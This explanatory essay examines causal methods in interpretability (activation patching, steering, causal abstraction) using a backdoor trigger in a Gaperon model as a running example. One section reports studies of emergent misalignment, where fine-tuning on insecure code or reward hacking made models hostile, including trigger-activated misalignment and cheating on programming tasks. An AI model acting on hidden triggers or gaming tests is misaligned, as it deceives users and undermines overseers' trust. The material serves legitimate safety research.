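A driver can start a car with a flat battery by letting it roll downhill and releasing the clutch. This shows that the turning wheels can start the engine, but the starter motor normally does it.

Suppose an experimenter gives a Gaperon model an English question without the Latin trigger phrase, adds numbers to the activations at layer 15, and gets a French answer. The added numbers caused the French in that run, but they may not have acted by the route that the trigger uses. Kulumba and colleagues' probes classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle layers, so pushing the activations in those layers towards those of ordinary French text would probably imitate a French prompt rather than the trigger.

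An internal value normally causes a difference in behaviour if it differs between ordinary runs with and without the behaviour, and if that difference affects the output. Using a value to control behaviour requires only that some change to it affects the output, even if that change never happens in ordinary runs.

### A patch that opens a new route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can look like a normal cause by combining an activation that varies but has no effect with one that has an effect but doesn't vary. In their example, a network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values, and adds up two of them:

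$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \quad \text{output} = h_3 + 2h_2$$

The output always equals $x$, and it gets there through $h_3$. Nothing reads $h_1$, and $h_2$ is silent on every input.

Researchers often patch a *direction*, a fixed mixture of several activations, because networks seem to spread information over many neurons. Patching along a direction replaces the activations' component in that direction and keeps everything at right angles to it unchanged. For the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$, this means copying the sum $h_1 + h_2$ from another run while keeping the difference $h_1 - h_2$.

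Suppose the experimenter copies the sum from a run with $x = -1$ into a run with $x = +1$. The copied sum is $-1$ and the original difference is $1$, so $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = -1$. The output becomes $1 + 2 \times (-1) = -1$, the same as in the run with $x = -1$.

| What the experimenter copies | $h_1, h_2, h_3$ after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ alone | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |
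| $h_2$ alone | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The sum $h_1 + h_2$ | 0, −1, 1 | −1 |
| $h_3$ | 1, 0, −1 | −1 |

Patching the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$ controls the output perfectly, but copying both in full changes nothing. Patching the sum works because $h_1$ differs between the runs and the patch adds half of that difference to $h_2$, which never receives it in an ordinary run. An experimenter who tried only the sum might wrongly conclude that it carries $x$ through the network.

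### The same pattern in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this pattern in a task where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to ignore, and the name mover heads in later layers use that signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them and seems to play little part in the task.

The researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it has the largest possible effect on the output. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means the patch removed the preference.

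| Location | Trained direction | Same direction without its unread part | Everything at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The unread part matters because this MLP has 3,072 internal values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later. Those dimensions play the role of $h_1$. Removing them from the trained direction eliminated most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. (For the residual stream, "unread" means unread by the three name movers, because some later component reads every part of it.)

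Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction that controlled the answer, with an even stronger effect. So finding such a direction in the trained MLP isn't evidence of what the MLP learned.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom had developed the search method, rejected the name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think such directions show how networks spread information over neurons.

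One of Wu and colleagues' arguments is that the test for an illusion would also classify $h_3$, the normal cause, as an illusion. Moving in the direction $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ doesn't change the output, because $2 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. Subtracting this part from the $h_3$ direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ with only this remainder, the output rises from 1 to 1.8, whereas patching $h_3$ raises it to 5. The remainder has only 20% of the effect, so $h_3$ looks like an illusion.

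This result depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. The remainder is shorter, so using it unscaled replaces only part of the activation's component in that direction. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result, because the rescaled patch produces 5, the full effect.

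Rescaling doesn't fix the test, because the misleading diagonal then passes as well. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than $h_3$ keeps. The output of this network depends on one combination, $2h_2 + h_3$, and removing the unread part of any direction leaves a multiple of that combination. The three-neuron example therefore can't show whether the test works. An MLP with 768 outputs has many more combinations for the test to distinguish, so the measurements in GPT-2 small are better evidence.

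Wu and colleagues object to those measurements too. The MLP direction reduced the model's preference by 46.7% but changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A percentage reduction can mislead when the preference is small to begin with. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% halves the preference without changing the answer. But the model's normal preference averages 3.5 logits, so even half of it is a substantial shift. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure in the original paper, arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, and that three with an effect of this size would change the answer. Still, the direction they found in GPT-2 small gives only partial control over the model's behaviour, while the one in the three-neuron network gives complete control.

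The deeper disagreement concerns how to describe cancellation. Since $2h_2 = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2)$, the network's output also equals

$$h_3 + (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2)$$

In ordinary runs both brackets equal $x$, so they cancel. On this description, the sum carries $x$ to the output, and an equally strong signal opposes it. Wu and colleagues accept this kind of description as genuine. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't rule such descriptions out, but they expect a misleading direction in almost every MLP between two communicating components. It would be surprising if all those MLPs contained strong signals that cancelled almost exactly.

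Whether $h_1$ and $h_2$ are idle or cancel exactly, together they contribute nothing to the difference between an ordinary run with $x = 1$ and one with $x = -1$. The choice between these descriptions therefore matters less than it seems for identifying what normally causes the output. Patching larger pieces as well as single directions would show that the two together contribute nothing. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because a signal in a single position can't bypass it.

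### Editing a fact where the model doesn't keep it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where a language model recalls facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They corrupted the words for the subject with random noise, restored activations one at a time, and found that restoring some MLP layers brought back the right answer. They then changed facts by editing the weights of one such layer. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the facts were stored.

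Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that causal tracing did not predict where editing a fact in a language model would succeed. Edits also worked in layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

Makelov and colleagues' explanation is that the edit adds a small rule to a layer's output weights, which writes a certain vector (the new answer) when the activations match a certain pattern (the subject). This can work in any layer where the subject is recognisable and whose output later layers read, even if the layer had nothing to do with the fact. In the three-neuron network, changing one weight is enough. If a developer changes the output weight on $h_1$ from 0 to −2, the output becomes $x - 2x = -x$. The edit reverses the network's behaviour through $h_1$, which the network had never used.

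In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated such edits in layers 20 to 35 by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that the original network did not use, the intervention had almost no effect, so it depended on that unused part.

Later studies found that edited facts often behave unlike learned ones. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which edits disappeared when researchers paraphrased the question, and Makelov and colleagues cite work in which facts that follow from the edited one did not change. This would happen if an edit added a new route to the answer and left the old one in place, though an edit at the right location could also fail to spread. If an edit to layer 12 stopped Gaperon's French answers, it would be a useful repair, but it would not show that layer 12 had produced the French.

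### Steering

Steering is a simpler means of control, in which the experimenter adds a vector to the activations while the model writes, usually at every new token. A common way to find the vector is to average the activations over texts that express a concept, such as trust or a place name, and subtract the average over neutral texts. Adding a multiple of this vector, $h' = h + \alpha v$, can make the model express the concept more, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering.

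Steering is unreliable, however. A probe may read a concept from a layer very accurately while adding the probe's direction to the same layer changes little, as Joshi and colleagues note with reference to a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tried to explain why by asking what determines the effect of a small push. They measured the expression of a concept by the total probability of the next tokens associated with it. If $r$ is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, and $Jv$ is the change that the vector $v$ makes to each token's logit, then the change in that probability is approximately

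$$\sigma_p(Jv) \times \sigma_p(r) \times \mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where the standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

- *Capacity*, the first factor, measures how strongly the push changes the output at all.
- *Responsiveness*, the second, measures how much room the context leaves for the concept. If the tokens have a total probability of $q$, it equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so it is small when the concept is very unlikely or already certain.
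- *Alignment*, the third, measures how far the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

Suppose a vector raises the logit of every French token by 0.1 and leaves the others alone. In a context where French tokens have a total probability of 50%, the vector raises that total by about 2.5 percentage points. In a context where the total is 0.1%, the increase is only about 0.01 points, about 250 times less.

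Shafran and Geva tested four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on 50 concepts. Low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%, while low alignment could make a vector suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The formula already implies that a low factor should weaken the effect, at least for small pushes, so the more informative result is how much the factors depend on context. They computed the direction that best promoted a concept in each context, then tried it in other contexts. There it kept at most about 40% of the alignment of the best local direction, and less than 10% in early layers. A fixed steering vector is therefore often far from the best direction for the context in which it is used.

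The analysis also helps with controlling models. Each model's output was sensitive to only a few dozen of the thousands of directions at a layer. Restricting probes to those directions improved the median steering score by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

None of this identifies the normal cause, and it wasn't meant to. In the three-neuron network, moving the activations one unit along $h_3$ changes the output by 1, compared with 1.41 along the diagonal and 2 along $h_2$. The neuron with the greatest capacity to change the output is therefore $h_2$, which does nothing in an ordinary run. To find the normal cause, a researcher also has to measure how far the activations move along each direction without intervention.

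### Activations outside the normal range

In that network, the misleading patch sets $h_2$ to −1, a value it never takes otherwise. Training shapes how later layers respond to the activations that ordinary text produces, and their response to other activations is a by-product. An intervention that pushes activations outside their normal range can therefore reveal facts about the network's arithmetic that are irrelevant to its behaviour in use.

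An experimenter who keeps raising the steering strength $\alpha$ until the model mentions a concept may be measuring how the model breaks down, rather than what normally makes it mention the concept. Shafran and Geva increased the strength of their steering vectors and had a language model judge the fluency of the text. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens that were already among the likeliest 2.5%. In Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, that is still 3,200 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for a different answer. In Llama and Mistral, much more of the probability went to other tokens only at strengths where fluency had collapsed.

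An intervention that creates an unusual state can still show which route the network normally uses. Copying $h_3$ from the run with $x = -1$ gives the hidden values 1, 0 and −1. No input produces that combination, because every input makes $h_1$ and $h_3$ equal, yet the patch identifies the route correctly. Wu and colleagues write that patches of this kind stay within the activations that inputs can produce, but this is true only when an experimenter copies the whole layer.

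The two patches differ in that $h_3$ is −1 in ordinary runs with the other output, while $h_2$ is 0 in every ordinary run. An experimenter can therefore record each patched component on ordinary prompts and check whether its patched value occurs there, and whether it occurs with the behaviour in question. Kulumba and colleagues' random noise would fail this check, which may be why some of their corrupted runs produced scraps of code instead of English. Activations copied from a prompt with a fake trigger would pass, at least when each component is checked separately.

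### Setting numbers and changing concepts

In a 2024 paper on missed causes, Mueller treats counterfactuals as easy to obtain in neural networks, because researchers can set any activation and rerun the model. But Joshi and colleagues, including Mueller, call counterfactual claims about a model's internals largely unverifiable.

The two positions conflict much less once we specify what the experimenter changes. Joshi and colleagues define a counterfactual query as asking, given an observed prompt, the activations it produced and the resulting output, what the output would have been with other activations. At temperature zero, anyone with the weights can find out by running the network once more with the activations changed. Joshi and colleagues also write that a claim of necessity for a particular prompt requires a structural model that specifies what stays fixed. A network with known weights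 is such a model, and the experimenter decides what to hold fixed. Mueller's earlier position is right for claims about setting activations.

It is a different kind of question to ask whether the answer would have been in English if the model had not recognised the phrase, because recognition is a concept and the model contains only numbers. The experimenter could overwrite the activations at the last position with those from a fake trigger, with those from the real trigger's tokens in shuffled order, or with noise. All three remove the trigger's signal, but each run shows exactly what happens with only one set of numbers, and the results may differ.

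To choose between them, the experimenter needs to know which numbers represent not recognising the phrase while everything else stays the same. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that reads sentiment and topic from text. If the two always vary together in the texts, no analysis of the activations can separate them, and a vector labelled "sentiment" may change both. Separating them requires texts in which one changes without the other, which is what Joshi and colleagues mean by controlled supervision. Their caution is justified for concepts of this kind.

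### How strongly researchers word their claims

Two recent audits checked whether interpretability papers claim more than their methods can show. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each claim's method and wording on Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. In 53.5% of the claims they could classify, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. In most of these, the researchers had intervened on a component and then written that it "performs" a task or belongs to "the" circuit.

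The figure is less reliable than it looks. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main classifications under human oversight. When seven models repeated the work with fixed instructions, the share of claims classified as overstated ranged from 34% to 66%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42%. Much also depends on words with no agreed meaning. The audit's rules place "encodes" at the counterfactual level, so a researcher who trains a probe and writes that a layer encodes sentiment has overclaimed by two levels. But Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors lists the same word under association, which would make the sentence acceptable. They present the result as evidence of unsettled vocabulary, not of false findings, and it doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

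Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for the assumptions under which an experiment would establish the causal claim, and they list three for activation patching.

1. The components under study include all the routes to the behaviour.
2. The patch doesn't activate a parallel route that is normally silent.
3. The measured quantity captures the behaviour of interest.

The diagonal patch violates the second assumption. Measuring its effect on the output cannot reveal this, because the effect is exactly what the experimenter hoped to see. Lin and Liu are right that a large effect does not by itself justify an interpretation, and that many papers report only the effect.

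Their main result is that none of 30 papers had a section devoted to such assumptions. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and other basic details, which can't show whether the main text has such a section. The coders also agreed only slightly better than chance on how far the papers disclosed their assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In a smaller audit, a single coder searched the main texts of ten papers and found no dedicated section either, though six of the ten discussed some of their assumptions. Those six partial discussions are probably the more useful finding, because a paper can state its assumptions clearly without giving them a heading.

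### Is control enough?

Some researchers think the search for normal causes is often unnecessary. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for their ultimate goals and judge a method by how well it performs on them. If adding a vector keeps a model's answers in English, a developer who wants English answers can use it without knowing whether it works through the mechanism that normally determines the language.

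Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. They cite probes that worked on one kind of data but failed on another. These probes were built on features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many rarely active parts.

In the three-neuron network, for example, copying the sum $h_1 + h_2$ controls the output perfectly for every pair of inputs, so the patch would pass any test of control. But if further training shrinks the unread value $h_1$ to 0, as common training settings tend to do with weights that serve no purpose, the sum is always 0 and copying it does nothing. Copying $h_3$ still works, and the network's output is the same as before on every input. A method of control that relies on something the network doesn't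 use can therefore stop working without any change in the network's ordinary behaviour.

How much this matters depends on how the developer will use the method. A developer who steers one model on familiar kinds of prompt, and retests the steering after every update, can rely on the measured success rate. If the steering also has to work on prompts nobody has tried, the developer needs another reason to trust it, such as knowing that the vector acts on the route the model normally uses. That knowledge doesn't guarantee success, because the best direction for a concept varied with context in Shafran and Geva's experiments even when the model stayed the same.

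## At what level should the cause be described?

When the Latin phrase makes a Gaperon model answer in French, one person may name a string of letters as the cause, another a phrase that the model recognises, and a third a vector in the middle layers. All three can be right about that run, but their descriptions imply different things about other runs. For example, changing the word order should stop the model from answering in French if the exact string matters, but may not if the model responds to something looser.

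### The pigeon and the scarlet triangle

In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Someone shows it a scarlet triangle, and it pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but Yablo thought its being red was a better candidate for the cause, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle. He used the term *proportionality* for having neither too much detail nor too little. In this case "scarlet" is too specific, because the exact shade of red made no difference, and "coloured" is too general, because the pigeon ignores green things.

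Woodward restated the idea in terms of interventions. A good description of the cause should show which changes to it would change the effect, and it shouldn't separate states that lead to the same effect. "Red or not red" meets both conditions. "Scarlet or not scarlet" fails the first, because a triangle that isn't scarlet could be crimson, which the pigeon pecks, or green, which it doesn't. We could use a list of every shade to predict when the pigeon pecks, but most of the list's distinctions would be irrelevant.

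By this standard, the exact Latin string is too specific a description of the cause, since most reorderings of its three words work nearly as well, while "three words of Latin" is too broad, since most Latin phrases do nothing. The right amount of detail also depends on which effect is being explained. Word order hardly affects which language the answer is in, but even a stray space in the prompt might change the answer's exact wording.

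Critics object that defenders of proportionality confuse a better explanation with a truer cause. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober argued in 2012 that a causal claim can be true without being proportional. If the triangle had been green instead of scarlet, the pigeon would not have pecked, so its being scarlet made a difference. In 2016, Laura Franklin-Hall added that Woodward's condition is too easy to meet. A variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, meets it, because every change in that variable changes whether the pigeon pecks. To favour "red", one has to add a requirement that the variable's values cover all the colours the triangle could have had.

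The objection is right that "This string caused the French answer" is true of the run, even though a different word order would have had the same effect. Proportionality still helps predict what happens in other cases. It matters most when researchers have seen one striking effect and want to know what else would produce it.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller data set. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and gets code with a security flaw that the answer doesn't mention. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues called *emergent misalignment*. GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers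 selected, and about 6% of the time on a larger set fixed in advance. The original model gave almost none. The 2026 journal version reports rates as high as 50%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

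"Fine-tuning on insecure code caused the hostile answers" is therefore true of the main experiment, but insecure code may be the wrong level of description. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect and also tested other data. One set contained reward hacking, in which a model games the test that scores its work. Another expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for "out-of-tune recorder solos". Together the studies give this pattern:

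| Fine-tuning data | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, in reply to ordinary requests | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| Insecure code, requested for teaching | No |
| Reward hacking | Yes |
| Unpopular tastes | Yes |
| Popular tastes | No |

The teaching control kept the insecure code in the answers but changed the requests. It rules out explanations of broad misalignment based on the code alone, such as its poor quality, its vocabulary, or the model learning to write it. The flaws still matter, because secure code in reply to ordinary requests did not cause broad misalignment. The effect therefore depended on the flawed code and the ordinary request together.

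The control doesn't show which feature of the request mattered, because in the teaching examples the user wants the flaw, the answer deceives nobody, and the prompt makes flawed code the expected reply. One natural description of the cause, "covertly harming the user", fits the rows about code but is too narrow to cover the unpopular tastes, since liking bad recorder music harms no one.

### One added sentence

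Tan and colleagues suggest that the three harmful data sets all fit a malicious assistant better than a helpful one, and that fine-tuning on them therefore shifts the model's general character. To test this, they added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the system prompt (the instruction that comes before the conversation) of every training example. They left the requests and answers unchanged, and removed the sentence after training. For all three data sets, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers to general questions but kept the narrow behaviour they had learned, such as writing insecure code.

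They call this *inoculation prompting*, and it can be selective. In a harmless example, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. In another experiment, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the added sentence, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the sentence was added only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

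Tan and colleagues propose that the sentence makes the trait less surprising, so training does less to change the model's general behaviour. The arithmetic of training supports this, because when a model learns to produce a word to which it gives probability $p$, the push on that word's logit is proportional to $1 - p$. Suppose a Spanish first word has a probability of 2% after an ordinary prompt and 98% after "You always speak in Spanish". Adding the sentence reduces $1 - p$ from 0.98 to 0.02, which makes the push 49 times smaller. The sentence doesn't make capitals more likely, so the push towards capitals stays about the same.

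The meaning of the sentence matters. In the insecure-code experiment, a sentence about subtle errors in the model's code worked, and so did the general one about malice. A placebo that described a model writing code but didn't mention errors had no such benefit, and neither did an irrelevant string of characters. So the length of the prompt and the mere presence of extra text are not the cause.

Another experiment changed what a sentence meant to the model. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob." and in capitals after "You are Alice.", then used both sentences as inoculations. "You are Bob." suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct statement did, though it had not worked before this training. The same string had a different effect because the model now associated it with Spanish. "You are Alice." had a weaker effect on capitals,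 for unknown reasons.

Even so, "any sentence with the right meaning" describes the cause too broadly. Prompts that mentioned malice removed almost all the misalignment from insecure code, while prompts that mentioned only being evil removed somewhat less. Few people would have predicted that difference from the meanings of the words. Inoculation also had a side effect in GPT-4.1, where inoculating against Spanish made the model learn capitals less well, though this didn't happen in Qwen.

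Inoculation prompting can also weaken a trigger. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, whose prompts contained a special string, and 6,000 examples of secure code, whose prompts did not. The model became misaligned when the string was present. An inoculation prompt that described malicious behaviour in response to "an unusual token" largely prevented this, although it didn't name the string. Prompts that described malice or unusual behaviour without mentioning a trigger were much less effective.

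These results suggest that the request in the teaching control may also work as an inoculation, because asking for insecure code as teaching material makes the flaws less surprising. Tan and colleagues found that certain system prompts still led both kinds of model to give misaligned answers. One prompt, used on inoculated models, mentioned only the security of the model's code. The teaching request may therefore have tied the misalignment to particular contexts instead of preventing the model from learning it.

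Tan and colleagues studied only fine-tuning on example answers. Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores for its own attempts. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks and became broadly misaligned. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable cut the misalignment by 75–90%, although they still cheated on over 99% of tasks. Models that cheated at the same rate differed greatly in their other behaviour, so cheating is too coarse a description of the cause.

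### A persona or weakened safety training

In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare the models' activations before and after fine-tuning, and found several features that had become more active. They called the most important one a "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it was most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Steering the original model along this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering misaligned models away from it made such answers less common.

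The feature also became more active when fine-tuning made models misaligned, without any intervention on the activations. This is better evidence than successful steering alone, and it makes the feature a good candidate for part of the normal cause. Calling the feature a "persona" is a further interpretation. The researchers based the name on the texts where the feature was active, and another reader might have called it a feature for villains' dialogue.

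*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the change as erosion of the model's earlier safety training. The two accounts are partly compatible, since safety training may normally keep such a feature inactive. But erosion alone doesn't explain why fine-tuning on secure code or teaching requests, which are also narrow datasets, had no such effect. Wang and colleagues also found that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour, which suggests that the earlier safety training was still largely intact, though possibly weakened.

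A complete list of the changed weights would be accurate but far too specific, because training again from another random seed would give a different list and probably similar behaviour. The persona description covers many such lists and several data sets, but it doesn't specify exactly which activations count as the persona. Without that, it is hard to say what intervening on the persona would involve.

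### A sum with an intermediate total

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a high-level description of a network is accurate. Researchers write the description as a small algorithm, then match each of its variables to a part of the network. The description is accurate if interventions on the algorithm and the matching interventions on the network have the same results.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain the idea in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that the network first computes $a = x + y$, stores $a$ at a particular location, and then adds $z$. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). In the hypothesised algorithm, this changes $a$ from 3 to 9 and leaves $z$ at 3, so the output should be 12. If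 the network also outputs 12, it passes the test for this pair of inputs.

This particular pair can't separate the hypothesis from its closest rivals. If the location stored $y + z$ instead, the output would be $1 + 11 = 12$, and if it stored $x + z$, it would be $10 + 2 = 12$. Copying from a run on (4, 7, 9) does separate them:

| What the location stores | Output after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying from (4, 7, 9) |
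|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 14 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 17 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

In general, let $\tau$ translate states of the network $L$ into states of the algorithm $H$, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. The algorithm is an exact abstraction if, for every intervention $i$ in the chosen set,

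$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. For large language models, researchers usually hope only for an approximate match, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* points out. A common measure of the match is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

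Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it perfectly added three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, each from 1 to 10. They then searched each of its 12 layers for the variables of several algorithms. They could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the full sum by layer 11. In the layers between, the algorithm that computes $x + y$ first fitted better than those that start with another pair, probably because the model has no access to $z$ when it processes $y$. But none of these simple algorithms fitted perfectly, so none describes the middle layers exactly.

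The full sum scored 100% at every layer, even in the early layers where the three numbers were still separate. The score was high there because the researchers were copying enough of the activations to carry everything that affected the answer, not because the model had already added the numbers. Pîslar and colleagues responded by combining algorithms, applying different ones to different inputs and leaving some inputs without an internal explanation. They found that an algorithm that explains more of the inputs tends to match the network less accurately.

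The formula for the Latin phrase, $F = (T \text{ AND } R) \text{ OR } O$, is a high-level description of the same kind. Suppose an experimenter copies the last-position activation from a triggered question about tulips into an English question about roses, and gets a French answer about tulips. The formula passes this test because its only output is the language of the answer. It would fail as a description of the whole answer, because changing $T$ should not change the topic.

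### Any network, any algorithm

The test depends on how freely researchers may match variables to activations. In the simplest approach, each variable corresponds to its own set of neurons. Researchers usually allow a linear mapping instead, which lets a variable correspond to a direction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the mapping can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an accurate abstraction of every network, given five assumptions:

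1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof relies on what the mapping can compute. Since the activations identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can calculate any intermediate total from them, whether or not the network does. When the experimenter changes that total, the mapping only has to select activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

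Mappings like this can sometimes be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the name task from the studies of GPT-2 small, with an algorithm whose one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. They used a small neural network as the mapping and matched the algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. The match was perfect even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover those models, and the problem looks worse than it would from the proof alone.

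A linear mapping gave more sensible results. In the largest model, its score rose during training as the model got better at the task, and came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument for linear mappings. In some cases the linear mapping also scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the mapping had partly learned the task too.

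### Several explanations of one small network

The number of explanations can be large even without such powerful mappings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. The researchers also looked for places where the network might implement either of two candidate algorithms, and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

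The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a location, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Some of these explanations are compatible. If two separate circuits can each compute XOR alone, the network may contain both, as in overdetermination. But two readings of the same neurons compete, because they assign different functions to the same activations. XOR has only four basic input combinations, so an experimenter has few ways to expose a wrong reading. Consistent with this, networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, but they reasonably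 ask for evidence that the problem goes away in larger models.

### Restricting the mapping and testing new cases

One reply is to allow only simple mappings, so that the test can fail. In their 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues matched whole activation vectors to the variables of a logical algorithm for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A model with 88% accuracy partly matched the algorithm, while one with 46% accuracy did not.

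Linear mappings aren't a complete solution, however. A network could add three numbers in one step, store and output the sum $s = x + y + z$, and also store unused copies $u = x$ and $v = z$. One linear mapping defines the intermediate total as $s - v$, which always equals $x + y$. Another defines it as $s - u$, which equals $y + z$. If the experimenter sets either total to a new value and holds the copies fixed, $s$ changes exactly as it would in an algorithm that computed that total first and then added the remaining number. Both algorithms match perfectly, although the network never computes either partial sum. Linear mappings may also be too strict, since some small networks store information in non-linear ways.

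Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept much of Sutter and colleagues' conclusion. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under any reversible mapping, because the mapping lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. Critics of proportionality draw the same distinction between a true cause and a useful description of it.

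According to Geiger and colleagues, a good explanation should predict what the network will do on untried inputs and after further training. Sutter and colleagues' own results show that such a test can work. A mapping scored low when the test sentences contained different names from the sentences used to train it. Both mappings of the adding network would fail the test if further training erased the unused copies, as would the patch on $h_1 + h_2$. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues, who used linear mappings to find the variables behind a model's answers and could then predict its behaviour on altered versions of the task, such as one with prices in an unfamiliar currency.

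*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two models share an interpretation without specifying what it is, which avoids having to choose an algorithm. The method makes variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect the task, then checks whether the activations of one model's variants are more similar to each other than to those of the other model's variants. A score of 1 means the models can't be told apart, and a score near 0 means they clearly differ. On the name task, the average score was 0.73 within one family of models and 0.92 within another, but only 0.13 between the families, which agrees with earlier studies of their circuits. The method still relies on a linear measure of similarity, so the question of which mappings to allow remains.

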